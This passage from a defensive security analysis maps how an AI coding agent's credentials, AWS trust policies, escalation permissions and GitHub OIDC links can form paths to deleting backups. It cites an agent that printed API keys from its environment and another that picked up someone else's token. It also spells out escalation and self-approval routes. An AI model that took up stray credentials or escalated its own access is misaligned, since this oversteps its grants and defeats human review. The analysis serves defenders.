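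The second item on the list affects flows most. On a plain reading, BloodHound can show that an agent starts a flow and that the flow uses a connection, but it cannot link the connection to the person whose login it contains. If that person can delete backups, the path stops at the connection and misses that access. An analyst would have to look up each connection's owner by hand and add the missing edge.

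Shamir argues that an edge belongs in an attack graph only if its meaning can be defended. That rule makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix, because a team that keeps chasing false paths will stop trusting the tool. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know that no path exists, because a path could depend on a relation that SpecterOps leaves out. SpecterOps also designed the collector not to read stored credentials or the contents of Key Vault, Azure's secrets store, so a token like the one at PocketOS wouldn't show up in the graph.

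### Secrets the agent can read

Agents often inherit whatever credentials are in a developer's environment. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), GitHub tokens, cloud profiles and tokens for publishing software packages. It also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, an average of about two per machine, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for secrets.

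To find these secrets before an agent does, an analyst can check the places a program would look. The test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) provides a checklist: environment variables, twelve well-known credential files, the folders where containers receive secrets, and the addresses where cloud machines get credentials for their own roles. The analyst should also check the files in the agent's working folder and any secrets store that the agent's credentials can open. If the agent must assume a role to open a store, the search will reach those secrets through an edge from that role.

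Programs pass their environment variables on to the programs they start. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a secret in the environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reaches the commands it runs and the local MCP servers it starts. An agent can expose such secrets without being attacked. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a program that left the API keys of four AI companies in every agent's environment. During one run, an agent listed its environment and printed all four keys.

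A company can shrink S by hiding secrets from the agent, but the common methods have gaps. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) separates secrets that a program can recognise by location, such as those in the folder for cloud logins, from those it can recognise only by name. The second kind includes ordinary project files, and blocking these can stop normal work. Filters can also miss a backup copy of a secret file if its name ends in ".bak". Claude Code can remove credentials from the environment of the programs it starts, but according to the handbook, this setting leaves GitHub tokens in place and misses any secrets that don't look like secrets.

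A stronger method is to keep credentials in a vault that adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent's code never has them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a vault that does this for one approved address per connection. The agent can't copy a credential or use it elsewhere, but it can still send requests to the approved address, and the vault will add the credential to them. If that address belongs to a cloud service and the credential permits deleting backups, the agent can still delete them. The analyst should therefore keep the credential's identity in S, limited to the requests the vault allows.

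#### AIHound

AIHound, a free tool from the security company Netwrix, automates part of this inventory. Netwrix's *Introducing AIHound* says it checks where at least 14 popular AI tools store credentials on Windows, macOS and Linux. It reports API keys, login tokens and MCP server credentials in plain text, and flags credential files that any user of the machine can read.

AIHound can export its results to BloodHound's free Community Edition as a graph. According to Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE*, the graph has nine types of node, including credentials, configuration files, environment variables, MCP servers and AI services. Its edges show, for example, which file contains a credential and which service that credential authenticates to. One of the 29 ready-made queries finds secrets that appear in several places, which helps when someone has removed one copy and assumes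 there are no others.

AIHound supplies candidates for S, but an analyst must trace the rest of the path to the backups. Netwrix describes edges from credentials to AI services, but none from a credential to the cloud principal it belongs to. Without that edge, a search can't continue from a key on a laptop to a role that deletes backups. AIHound also focuses on AI tools and might well have missed PocketOS's domain token, so a company would need a general secret scanner as well.

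### Granted or readable credentials

An analyst could build S by either of two rules. The narrow rule counts only the credentials somebody granted the agent for its work, including those of its machine's role and its tools. The broad rule adds every other credential the agent can read, whoever it belongs to. If S₁ is the narrow set and S₂ the broad one, then S₁ ⊆ S₂, so R(S₁) ⊆ R(S₂). The broad rule therefore includes every path the narrow rule does, and its only disadvantage is the extra work.

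That can be a lot of work. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which only 2,117 were valid. At that rate, an analyst who counted everything would record about ten invalid secrets for each valid one. The valid share may be higher inside a company, because people often cancel a key after it leaks in public and have less reason to cancel one on a laptop. Many of the valid secrets will also be harmless. The four API keys in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* were for AI services, and keys like that normally give no access to backups.

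A script can avoid much of this work by discarding most dead keys before the search begins, since many services have a harmless request that shows whether a key still works and whose it is. Live keys with no connection to backups stay in S but produce no paths, so nobody has to investigate them. The remaining alarms are mostly for live credentials that can reach backup deletion and that the agent isn't supposed to use.

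An agent can pick up someone else's token while doing its job, so those aren't necessarily false alarms either. In the PocketOS case, the agent found the domain token while trying to fix a credential mismatch, an ordinary problem in software work. The narrow rule would have left that token out. Telling agents not to read secrets doesn't reliably prevent this; the Claude Code handbook describes such an instruction as "a preference, not enforcement".

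The broad rule is therefore better for deciding whether an agent can reach backup deletion. It helps to label each credential in S as granted or merely readable, because the two require different fixes. To close a path that starts from a granted credential, the company has to change the agent's permissions or its task. Moving or cancelling a single secret may be enough if the path starts from a readable one.

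On a senior engineer's laptop, the broad rule may add nearly all of the engineer's permissions to the trace, and tracing them all could take longer than setting up the agent somewhere else. The company would then do better to run the agent in a container with only the credentials it needs and trace those.

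## How roles, trust policies and escalation form edges

After listing the agent's identities and the actions that threaten backups, an analyst still needs to find the edges between them. In AWS, many edges come from role assumption, in which policies explicitly let one principal act as another. Others come from permissions granted for a different purpose, such as deploying code, that happen to let a principal take over another identity.

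### When a principal can assume a role

Within an account, an Allow in either an identity-based or resource-based policy is normally enough to grant access. Role assumption is an exception because AWS (2025) requires the role's trust policy to allow the principal. A user whose own policy permits assuming every role in the account still can't assume one whose trust policy doesn't allow them.

The principal may also need its own `sts:AssumeRole` permission. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a principal in the role's account needs it if the trust policy names only the account, but not if the policy names that principal directly. A principal in another account always needs it, as AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* confirms.

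For a principal p and a role r, the rule is:

CanAssume(p, r) = Trusted ∧ (Permitted ∨ Named) ∧ WithinLimits ∧ ¬Denied

- *Trusted*: r's trust policy allows p, by naming p, p's account or everyone.
- *Permitted*: p's identity policies allow `sts:AssumeRole` on r.
- *Named*: p and r are in the same account, and the trust policy names p itself or everyone.
- *WithinLimits*: every organization-wide policy, permissions boundary and session policy that applies also allows the request.
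- *Denied*: at least one policy that applies explicitly denies the request.

A policy statement with conditions counts only if the request meets them.

The part in brackets matters when a company tries to close a path. Suppose RoleB, the role that can delete backups in the earlier example, is in the same account as RoleA and names RoleA in its trust policy. Removing `sts:AssumeRole` from RoleA's identity policy would not stop RoleA from assuming RoleB. The company would have to edit RoleB's trust policy or add an explicit Deny.

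Tools can get this rule wrong too. AWSHound is a free collector that turns AWS accounts into a BloodHound graph. According to SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), assuming a role requires both the trust policy and the principal's own policies to allow it, even within one account. AWS's documentation contradicts this in at least two places, and AWS is the better authority on its own system. If AWSHound works as SpecterOps describes, it would omit the edge from RoleA to RoleB in the case above. It records every trust relation as a separate `AWS_Trusts` edge, but its path search doesn't follow those edges. An analyst can list the `AWS_Trusts` edges within each account and add any missing paths by hand.

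### What can block the edge

AWS Organizations, the service for managing many accounts together, has two kinds of policy that cover whole accounts and limit permissions without granting any. A *service control policy* (SCP) limits what an account's principals can do. A *resource control policy* (RCP) limits what anyone can do to an account's resources, including its roles.

A service control policy (SCP) on the agent's account can stop the agent from assuming a role. But according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, SCPs don't affect principals from outside the organization. If a supplier runs an agent in its own account, the company needs a resource control policy (RCP) to set a limit on which of the company's roles that agent can assume, because RCPs apply to callers both inside and outside the organization (AWS, *Resource control policies (RCPs)*).

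SCPs also limit a role after someone has assumed it, because the session acts as a principal in the role's account. An SCP that denies backup deletion throughout the backup account therefore covers the roles there, whoever assumes them, except for *service-linked roles*, which AWS services use for their own work. An RCP can't protect an AWS Backup vault in the same way because RCPs don't cover AWS Backup, but it can protect backups in S3 and the company's own encryption keys.

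A permissions boundary that omits `sts:AssumeRole` blocks the edge, but AWS's documentation is inconsistent about users whom the role's trust policy names. *Update a role trust policy* states that the boundary must allow the action even for these users. AWS's general evaluation rules, however, state that a boundary that merely omits an action doesn't limit a user whom a resource policy in the same account names directly. An analyst trying to show that no path exists should draw the edge for such users until a test in a spare account shows whether the boundary blocks them.

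A session policy restricts only the session it comes with. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a session that can read and write files in a bucket but can't delete them, although its role can. If that session can assume a second role, the restriction doesn't carry over. AWS works out the new session's permissions from the second role and any session policy in the new request.

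Conditions are harder to assess because they depend on the request:

- An *external ID* is a string that an outside supplier has to provide when it assumes a customer's role. According to AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles*, external IDs aren't secret, and anyone who can view the trust policy can read them. It is safest to assume that the agent can supply one.
- A condition that requires multi-factor authentication is a better obstacle to an unattended agent, which normally has no authentication device.
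- A condition on the caller's network address limits where someone can assume the role, but not where they can use the credentials afterwards.
- A condition on tags is only as strong as the controls on who can change the tags.

AWSHound evaluates policies offline, so it often can't determine whether a condition would hold. In those cases it keeps any Allow it can't rule out and ignores any Deny it can't confirm. This will produce some false paths, but it is the right bias for testing an isolation claim.

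### Trust policies that name a whole account

A trust policy can name an account with an identifier that ends in `:root`, which covers all the account's principals, not only its root user. AWS describes this as delegating authority to the account. An administrator of that account decides which users and roles may assume the role by granting them `sts:AssumeRole`, and the role's owner doesn't control those grants.

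A trust policy that trusts a whole account can cover principals that didn't exist when it was written, as SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out. Suppose a role in a company's backup account trusts the whole production account so that one engineer can manage old backups. A year later, the company gives a coding agent in production a policy that allows `sts:AssumeRole` on every resource (`*`). According to AWS's *Grant a user permissions to switch roles*, this lets a user assume any role in any account that trusts the user's account. If nothing else blocks the request, the agent can now assume the backup role, even though nobody has changed the backup account and the agent's policy doesn't mention backups.

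A backup role's trust policy alone doesn't show who can assume the role. An analyst also needs the identity policies from every account the trust policy names, and has to repeat the check when those policies change.

AWS recommends naming specific principals in trust policies. When a policy names a role, AWS stores the role's unique ID, so if someone deletes the role and creates another with the same name, the new role doesn't inherit the trust. Some companies trust the whole account and add a condition on the principal's name. AWS doesn't convert that name to an ID, so a recreated role passes the condition. If the condition uses a wildcard such as `role/OpsRoles/*`, any future role in that path passes too. A principal that can create roles there and give them `sts:AssumeRole` can create its own edge to the backup role.

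Tools differ in which way they point trust edges. WithSecure Labs' *IAMGraph* describes a tool that links each user and role to a node for its account and draws a `TRUSTS` edge from a role to whatever the role trusts. In BloodHound, an edge always points in the direction of attack or privilege, so the edge for role assumption runs from the principal to the role. An analyst who merges data from both tools has to reverse the `TRUSTS` edges and check that the principal has the permission it needs to assume the role. A trust policy can also name an outside issuer of login tokens, which creates a federated link.

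### Permissions that lead to another identity

Some permissions create edges that no trust policy shows. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public library of more than 60 permissions and permission combinations that let an AWS principal gain further access. The library sorts these escalation paths into five classes and lists the permissions each one requires, along with its *prerequisites*, meaning what the environment must already contain for the path to work.

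The table uses examples from EC2 and from Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs called *functions*.

| Class | Example of the permission | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Self-escalation: a principal changes its own permissions | `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` | A policy that applies to the principal and that it may edit |
| Principal access: it gains another identity directly | `iam:CreateAccessKey` on another user | A user with permissions that the principal lacks |
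| New PassRole: it gives a role to a resource it creates | `iam:PassRole` with `ec2:RunInstances` | A role that trusts EC2 and has an instance profile, which connects roles to virtual machines |
| Existing PassRole: it alters a resource that already has a role | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` | A function whose role has useful permissions, and something that runs the function |
| Credential access: it reads a resource that may contain credentials | `lambda:ListFunctions` | Working credentials in a function's environment variables |

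Datadog doesn't discuss backups, but each class could lead to a role that deletes them.

Through *self-escalation*, a principal that can edit its own policy could give itself `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` without assuming a backup role. For backups in another account, it could give itself permission to assume a backup role there that trusts the principal's whole account. Permissions boundaries and SCPs still apply, so the analyst should draw only the edges they allow.

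*Principal access* could give the agent the identity of a user who manages backups. This class also includes `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy`, the permission to edit a role's trust policy. Security Risk Advisors, a security consultancy, explains that anyone who holds this permission on a role can change the trust policy to give their own role access. The safety of a backup role with a narrow trust policy therefore depends on which principals can rewrite that policy.

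*New PassRole* paths depend on which service the backup role trusts. A principal can't pass a role to a virtual machine if the role trusts only AWS Backup. A general maintenance role that trusts EC2 and can delete snapshots would create a path to backup deletion. The company can remove this edge by limiting `iam:PassRole` to the roles that the agent's deployments need.

*Existing PassRole* paths seem the most likely to matter for a coding agent, because updating functions may be its job. Suppose a company runs a function every night to delete old snapshots. The function's role needs permission to delete snapshots, and the schedule already triggers the function. An agent that can change the function's code can therefore reach deletion without holding `iam:PassRole`, so a review of who holds that permission would miss this path. CloudFormation, AWS's service for building infrastructure from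 templates, creates similar edges. SpecterOps notes that if a stack (a set of resources built from one template) deploys with a privileged role, anyone who can update the stack effectively holds that role.

*Credential access* had no entries in the library in December 2025, because Datadog wasn't sure the class belonged there. The permission only lets a principal look for credentials, and whether it finds any depends on what people have left in the places it can read. The PocketOS token is a reason to include these edges anyway. AWSHound doesn't collect the contents of functions' environment variables, so the analyst has to add them by hand.

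Escalation permissions need the same checks as role assumption. In an example from SpecterOps, a deployment role's identity policy lets it create functions, update their code and pass them any role. AWSHound draws no New PassRole edges from this role to the roles that Lambda can use, because its permissions boundary doesn't include `iam:PassRole`. The boundary does include `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`, so if the account also had the snapshot-cleaning function described above, the deployment role could still reach deletion by changing that function's code.

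Some edges require several permissions together. A principal that can create roles, attach policies to them and assume roles can make itself an administrator even if no privileged role exists yet. AWSHound represents this combination as one edge to the account and records which policy supplied each permission.

### Paths to a role that isn't an administrator

In Datadog's library, each path has one list of prerequisites for reaching an administrator and another for gaining any additional permissions. For passing a role to a new virtual machine, the lists differ only in that the administrator list requires the role to have administrative permissions. To search for threats to backups, an analyst can start with the shorter list and add the requirement that the role can perform an action in T or reach a principal that can.

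IAM-Deescalate, a tool from Unit 42, considers a non-administrator principal risky if it has a path to an administrator, so it can miss an agent whose path ends at a backup role.

Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) describes deliberately vulnerable test environments that analysts can use to check whether a tool finds such paths. In one, a chain of three roles ends at a storage bucket rather than an administrator.

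Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025) describes a search for escalation paths. Neph, a graph tool that was then an early release, can list the principals with a chosen set of risky permissions. The analyst then looks for principals that lack those permissions but can assume a role that has them, and simulates the `sts:AssumeRole` request to check that it would succeed. To search for paths to backup deletion, an analyst could replace the usual escalation permissions with those in T.

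BloodHound Enterprise can show a path to a role that can delete backups, but an analyst would also have to identify those roles and mark them as targets. SpecterOps' list of the AWS services the product covered at launch in July 2026 doesn't include AWS Backup, and support for RDS was still planned.

### The organization's management account

Each AWS organization has one *management account*, the account that created it. In the graph, this account is a node with edges into the member accounts, usually including the one that holds the backups. These edges often come from a role called `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`, which trusts the management account and has administrator permissions in the member account. *AWS Organizations Defaults & Pivoting* (Weston and Frichette) identifies this role as a default in member accounts that a company creates through the organization.

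The management account's node should represent control of the account, because having an identity there doesn't by itself give access to the member accounts. A reporting role, for example, can't enter them without `sts:AssumeRole` or some other path. In AWSHound, edges that mean "can become administrator of this account" point to the account's node, and further edges lead from the node to the account's contents. Adding an edge from every principal to its account node would therefore create false paths from those principals to the account's contents.

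The management account can also reach member accounts through CloudFormation *StackSets*, which deploy the same resources to many accounts. A set-up guide from JupiterOne, a security software company, uses a StackSet to create a role in every member account, including new ones as they are added. Someone with the necessary permissions could also use a StackSet to give the backup account a role that can delete backups. According to the guide, a *delegated administrator*, a member account with some of the management account's powers, can create these StackSets too, so that account also needs edges to the other accounts.

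If an SCP is all that prevents a role from deleting backups, a principal in the management account with permission to detach it can restore the role's access. Detaching the SCP changes *WithinLimits* in the formula and can make an existing edge usable, but it creates no new link between identities. SCPs don't restrict principals in the management account, and RCPs don't protect resources there. A company that relies on these policies should keep both its agents and its backups out of that account.

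Deleting `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` from the backup account removes one edge but can also leave the account out of the graph. AWSHound can use that role to collect data from all the member accounts, and it skips any account it can't enter, recording the skip only in its log. An analyst should check the log and collect the backup account's data with separate read-only credentials.

### The corresponding edges in Azure and Google Cloud

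In Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal, not an identity that the principal assumes. The edges there come from inherited grants and from identities that programs use.

In Azure, a *role assignment* gives a principal a role at a *scope*: a management group, a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. Everything below that scope inherits the assignment. If an agent has Backup Contributor on a subscription, it has that role on every Recovery Services vault in the subscription, even without an assignment on the vaults themselves. The graph therefore needs edges from each scope to what it contains. AWS has no direct counterpart to this inheritance, because its organization-wide SCPs and RCPs only limit access.

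Azure's closest equivalent to self-escalation is `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write`, the permission to create role assignments. A principal that holds it without restrictions can assign itself the Backup Contributor role anywhere within the permission's scope.

A *managed identity* is an identity that Azure maintains for a program. If a virtual machine has one, software on the machine can request tokens for it without a stored password. A principal that can run commands on the machine therefore has an edge to the identity, and from there to any vault where the identity has a suitable role. This resembles AWS's Existing PassRole class. A principal needs permission to assign an existing managed identity and to change the target machine before it can put that identity on another machine.

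Google Cloud's equivalent of role assumption is *service-account impersonation*, in which a principal obtains short-lived credentials for a service account. The principal needs `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` on that account. One grant is normally enough, even if the principal and the service account belong to different projects, so an analyst doesn't need to find the two-sided permission that AWS requires between accounts.

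*Attachment* is a separate edge. A principal that has `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` on a service account and permission to create virtual machines can create one that runs as that account.

| Edge | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as another identity directly | `sts:AssumeRole`, with a trust policy that allows it | Add a credential to a program's service principal | `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` |
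| Attach an identity to new compute | `iam:PassRole` with permission to create the resource | Permission to assign the managed identity and create the machine | `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` with permission to create the resource |
| Use compute that already has an identity | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`, for example | `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action`, for example | Permission to change the resource, often with `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` |

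Google's grants also pass down from the organization to its folders, projects and resources. If an administrator grants an agent `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` on a whole project, the agent can impersonate every service account in it, including any that someone later creates to manage backups. Granting the permission on one service account avoids this.

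## How federated links carry an identity into the backup account

An agent outside the cloud can also reach a backup account through a federated link, even if it starts with no AWS credentials. For a coding agent, the link to check first is usually the one from GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

### How a build pipeline gets an AWS role

GitHub Actions runs *build pipelines*, the automated steps that test code and deploy it. A file in the repository, called a *workflow*, defines these steps and groups them into *jobs*. A job that deploys to AWS needs AWS credentials. It can use a long-lived key stored at GitHub, or it can get temporary credentials through *OpenID Connect* (OIDC), a standard for signed login tokens. GitHub describes how to set up the second method, which works like this:

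1. An administrator registers GitHub as an identity provider in the AWS account and names it in a role's trust policy.
2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for a token. The workflow needs the `id-token: write` permission to do this.
3. GitHub signs a token that contains *claims*, or statements about the job. The *issuer* claim identifies GitHub, the *audience* claim identifies the service the token is meant for, and the *subject* claim identifies the repository and usually the branch.
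4. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
5. AWS verifies the signature and compares the claims with the trust policy. If they match, it returns temporary credentials for the role.

The job has no AWS identity before the last step, so no identity policy can block the request. Whether the request succeeds depends on the role's trust policy and any resource control policy that covers the role. By default, all GitHub customers' tokens have the same issuer, and AWS's ready-made login step for GitHub workflows also uses the same audience for everyone. In that case, only the token's subject distinguishes a company's own jobs from a stranger's.

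### How a loose condition widens the edge

The examples in AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* and in GitHub's guide show how much depends on the subject condition. Here a company called `octo-org` has a repository called `octo-repo`:

| Subject the trust policy accepts | Who can use the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of that repository |
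| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*` | Jobs on any branch, pull request or environment of that repository |
| `repo:octo-org/*` | Jobs in any of the company's repositories |
| Anything, because the policy has no subject condition | Jobs in any repository on GitHub, including strangers' |

An administrator can easily create the third policy by accident, because the AWS console requires an organization name but fills in a wildcard if the repository and branch are left blank. An agent that can edit the company's documentation repository could then use a role meant for deploying its payment system.

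AWS now rejects a new GitHub trust policy if the subject condition is missing or consists only of wildcards. AWS doesn't check existing roles until someone edits their trust policies, according to its *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. As AWS describes the check, `repo:*` would pass, although it matches every repository on GitHub.

Even a precise condition that relies on names could admit the wrong repository. GitHub (2026) explains that if someone else took over an abandoned organization or repository name, their jobs could get tokens with the old subject, which AWS would still accept. Repositories created or renamed after 15 July 2026 therefore have permanent ID numbers in the subject, as in `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789`. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in.

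The new format could also lead someone to write an overly broad trust policy. Renaming a repository changes its subject, so the existing policy no longer matches and deployments fail. Someone in a hurry might fix this by accepting `repo:octo-org*`, which also matches any other organization whose name begins with "octo-org".

AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies can also test some other GitHub claims. GitHub's guide still states that AWS doesn't support this, but AWS is the better authority on its own policies. A tool that reads only the subject claim may therefore show edges that another condition blocks.

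#### How common the mistakes are

Researchers have found many roles that any GitHub user could assume, but their scans don't give a reliable estimate of the share of roles that are exposed. For Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023), researchers collected the names of more than 500 roles in over 275 AWS accounts from public workflow files. They tried to assume each role from an unrelated workflow and succeeded with "a number" of them. Some later reports wrongly treat all 500 as vulnerable.

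Other scans had similar results. Insomni'hack's 2024 conference slides, *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments*, report "dozens" of vulnerable roles. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* describes research from April 2023 that found the problem in dozens of public repositories connected to AWS or Google Cloud. Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* reports that the dating company found several affected organizations within hours, and that some of the roles belonged to AWS itself.

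AWS introduced its check in June 2025, after these scans. The scans tested only whether outsiders could get in, but a company tracing its own agent also needs to find policies that accept too many of its own repositories. Such policies could be common, because token-based login between GitHub Actions and AWS is common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of its customers, using data mostly from September 2026. Among those using GitHub Actions with AWS, 76% used token-based login and 54% used only that.

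One of the open roles in Datadog's 2023 scan could write to a backup. The UK's Government Digital Service used its role to copy its GitHub repositories into AWS, and the role could read and change every code repository in the AWS service that held the copies. The agency said an attacker might have been able to change how GOV.UK's applications behaved if it had needed to restore from a tampered copy. It fixed the role within 26 hours of Datadog's report.

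A reviewer could easily have missed that mistake. The agency defined the role in Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from code, and the code did contain a subject condition. But one block used the same key twice, and Terraform kept only the second entry, which checked the audience. An analyst should therefore read trust policies from AWS, not from the code that created them.

### Write access to a repository as an edge

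A coding agent normally needs to push changes to a repository. That repository contains the workflow file and the scripts and tests the workflow runs. If the agent can change any of them on a branch that the trust policy accepts, it can choose what the job does with the role's credentials. Write access to such a branch therefore lets the agent use the role, even if it has no AWS permissions.

For an agent a and a role r, the edge exists if there is some branch b for which:

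CanPush(a, b) ∧ Runs(b) ∧ Accepts(r, subject(b))

*CanPush* means the agent can get a change onto the branch, *Runs* means GitHub will run a job from it without someone else's approval, and *Accepts* means the role's trust policy matches the job's token. A company can remove the edge by making any one of these false for every branch.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a 2025 breach, investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, in which attackers followed a path of this kind. Malicious software stole a developer's GitHub token, which led the attackers to the credentials of a GitHub service account. With those they obtained the AWS role that the company's pipeline used for deployments. The role could create other roles, so the attackers had administrator access within 72 hours of the theft. They then terminated production servers and RDS databases, which may also have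 deleted the databases' automated backups.

Google Cloud recommends preventing pipelines that only update infrastructure from creating new CloudFormation stacks. This restriction would have blocked the step these attackers used, but it wouldn't necessarily make the pipeline safe, because updating an existing stack can also give access to a privileged role.

#### Branch rules

If the trust policy accepts only the main branch, the company can protect that branch in GitHub. It should require every change to go through a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) and be approved by someone other than the author. It should also cancel earlier approvals when new changes arrive, or an agent could add unreviewed code after the approval. Administrators can exempt people and programs from branch rules, so the analyst needs to check that the agent isn't exempt.

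These rules help only if the agent can't supply the approval. Depending on its permissions, a developer's GitHub token may let an agent approve other people's pull requests. If the agent can also open pull requests under its own account, it might be able to use the token to approve its own work. The reviewer also has to read every script the job runs, as well as the workflow file, because those scripts can use the credentials.

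#### Environments

GitHub also lets companies define *environments*, which are named deployment targets such as "production" with their own rules. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, if a job uses an environment, its subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch. A trust policy that accepts `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:prod` therefore doesn't restrict the branch. Without protection rules on that environment, an agent could use the role from any branch by naming the environment in the workflow.

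To close this gap, a company can limit the environment to named branches and require a reviewer to approve each job. GitHub allows up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one has to approve. By default, the person who started a deployment can approve it if they are on the list, so the company should turn on the setting that prevents this. Administrators can also bypass environment rules by default.

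According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, private repositories need the Enterprise plan to use required reviewers, while the cheaper Pro and Team plans offer only branch limits. A small company on one of those plans would have to combine a branch limit with rules on the branch itself.

Most workflows don't seem to use environments. *80% of GitHub Repos Still Use Static AWS Credentials in 2026* (TrustFix, 2026) reported that 13.9% of 54,767 public workflows that interact with AWS named one. This number is only a rough guide, because TrustFix sells a product for this problem and its post gives inconsistent figures for OIDC adoption. The environments that workflows name may also have no rules.

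#### GitHub's own coding agent

GitHub limits its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, more than a company might limit another agent. Copilot can push only to a new branch of its own or to the branch of a pull request where someone has mentioned it. It can't approve or merge pull requests, and by default workflows don't run on its changes until a person approves them. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that whoever asked for a pull request can't approve it.

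Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to let the Copilot coding agent's workflows run without approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). This approval matters most when a trust policy accepts every branch, including the agent's own. Without it, the agent could assume the role before anyone has reviewed its code. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or access its secrets, and tells reviewers to look closely at changes to workflow files.

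Other coding agents may have none of these limits. An agent running on a laptop with its developer's GitHub token can push wherever the developer can, and GitHub may not be able to distinguish the agent's pushes from the developer's.

### Single sign-on, Kubernetes and outside vendors

Employees often reach AWS through *single sign-on*, logging in once to an identity provider such as Okta or Entra. Many companies connect the provider to AWS with *SAML*, an older standard for signed login statements. In Datadog's 2026 data, 63% of organizations used only federated login for the AWS console. An agent can use such a link if it controls an employee's account or session at the provider. It can also do so if it can reset an employee's password or change who belongs to the group that receives the AWS role. A help-desk agent might have those permissions. Whoever controls the provider's signing key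 can produce valid login statements for any user, so the key belongs in the graph too.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers, gives its programs *service accounts*. In AWS's Kubernetes service, EKS, an administrator can link a service account to an AWS role in two ways. With *IAM roles for service accounts* (IRSA), the cluster issues signed tokens and the role's trust policy checks their subject, much as with GitHub. With *Pod Identity*, EKS keeps a list of which service account gets which role. In both cases, anyone who can run code under the service account has an edge to the role. That usually includes anyone who can deploy programs to the same part of the cluster. With Pod Identity, anyone who can change the list and pass the role also has an edge to it.

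AWS's check for missing subject conditions covers issuers that many customers share, such as GitHub. It doesn't require a particular claim from an issuer that belongs to one organization. Each EKS cluster has its own issuer, so a trust policy for IRSA could presumably omit the subject and let every service account in the cluster assume the role. Google Cloud describes another attack, in which intruders who could change a company's Kubernetes configuration obtained the token of a highly privileged service account belonging to its build system. An agent with permission to repair deployments may be able to make the same kind of change.

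Outside vendors, such as monitoring companies, often have a role in the customer's account that trusts the vendor's AWS account. To use that role, an agent would need to control the vendor's trusted identity or get the vendor's service to act for it. An agent with a key to the vendor's product might already be able to do the latter. The external ID in the trust policy helps prevent one of the vendor's customers from directing the vendor into another customer's account. Datadog (2024) found that 2% of vendor roles didn't enforce an external ID, while 10% of vendor integrations had permissions broad enough to read all the account's data or take over the account, so excessive permissions are probably a bigger problem than missing external IDs.

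### Joining the platforms in one graph

A correct scan of one platform can still miss these paths from an agent to the backups. An AWS scan can show that a role trusts a GitHub repository and can delete backups, but not who can push to that repository. A GitHub scan can show that the agent has push access, but it doesn't include the role's permissions in AWS.

BloodHound's *OpenGraph* lets analysts put data from several platforms into one graph. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph for BloodHound Enterprise* describes extensions for Okta, GitHub and Jamf, a service that manages Mac computers. Techzine (2026) also reported these extensions. BloodHound's commercial version also covers Entra and AWS. A graph built for cloud infrastructure can record that a role trusts GitHub, but it lacks the part of the path inside GitHub. SpecterOps claims that such graphs can't expose the identity relationships attackers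 use, which seems too strong.

OpenGraph data consists of a list of nodes and a list of edges. Each node has a unique identifier, one or more *kinds*, such as "repository" or "role", and optional properties. Each edge has a kind and runs from a start node to an end node. A company can define its own kinds, so it can add platforms that BloodHound has never covered.

The format doesn't supply the connections between platforms. A *joining edge* starts at a node from one platform and ends at a node from another, so whoever writes it needs information from both. For an agent that uses an employee's login, the path could look like this:

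| From | To | Where the edge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's Okta account | Their GitHub account | Joining edge, based on the company's single sign-on records |
| The GitHub account | A repository it can push to | GitHub data |
| The repository | An AWS role | Joining edge, based on the role's trust policy and GitHub's branch and environment rules |
| The AWS role | Permission to delete backups | AWS data, with the AWS Backup permissions added by hand if the collector omits them |

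A collector, the program that gathers a platform's data, can add a joining edge if its developers built in that feature; otherwise the analyst has to add the edge. SpecterOps says its AWS collector models SAML and web-identity login, both kinds of Kubernetes link, and roles that trust outside vendors. The graph may still lack an edge from a particular GitHub repository to a particular role. A company can check by picking a pipeline that it knows can assume a role and seeing whether the graph connects the two.

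An analyst who adds the edges by hand needs to use the same identifiers as the collectors, or the path will end at a duplicate node. If the trust policy uses a wildcard to accept every branch, edges drawn only from existing branches will miss any branch the agent creates later. Drawing the edge from the repository itself avoids this, as long as the agent can create branches there and run jobs on them.

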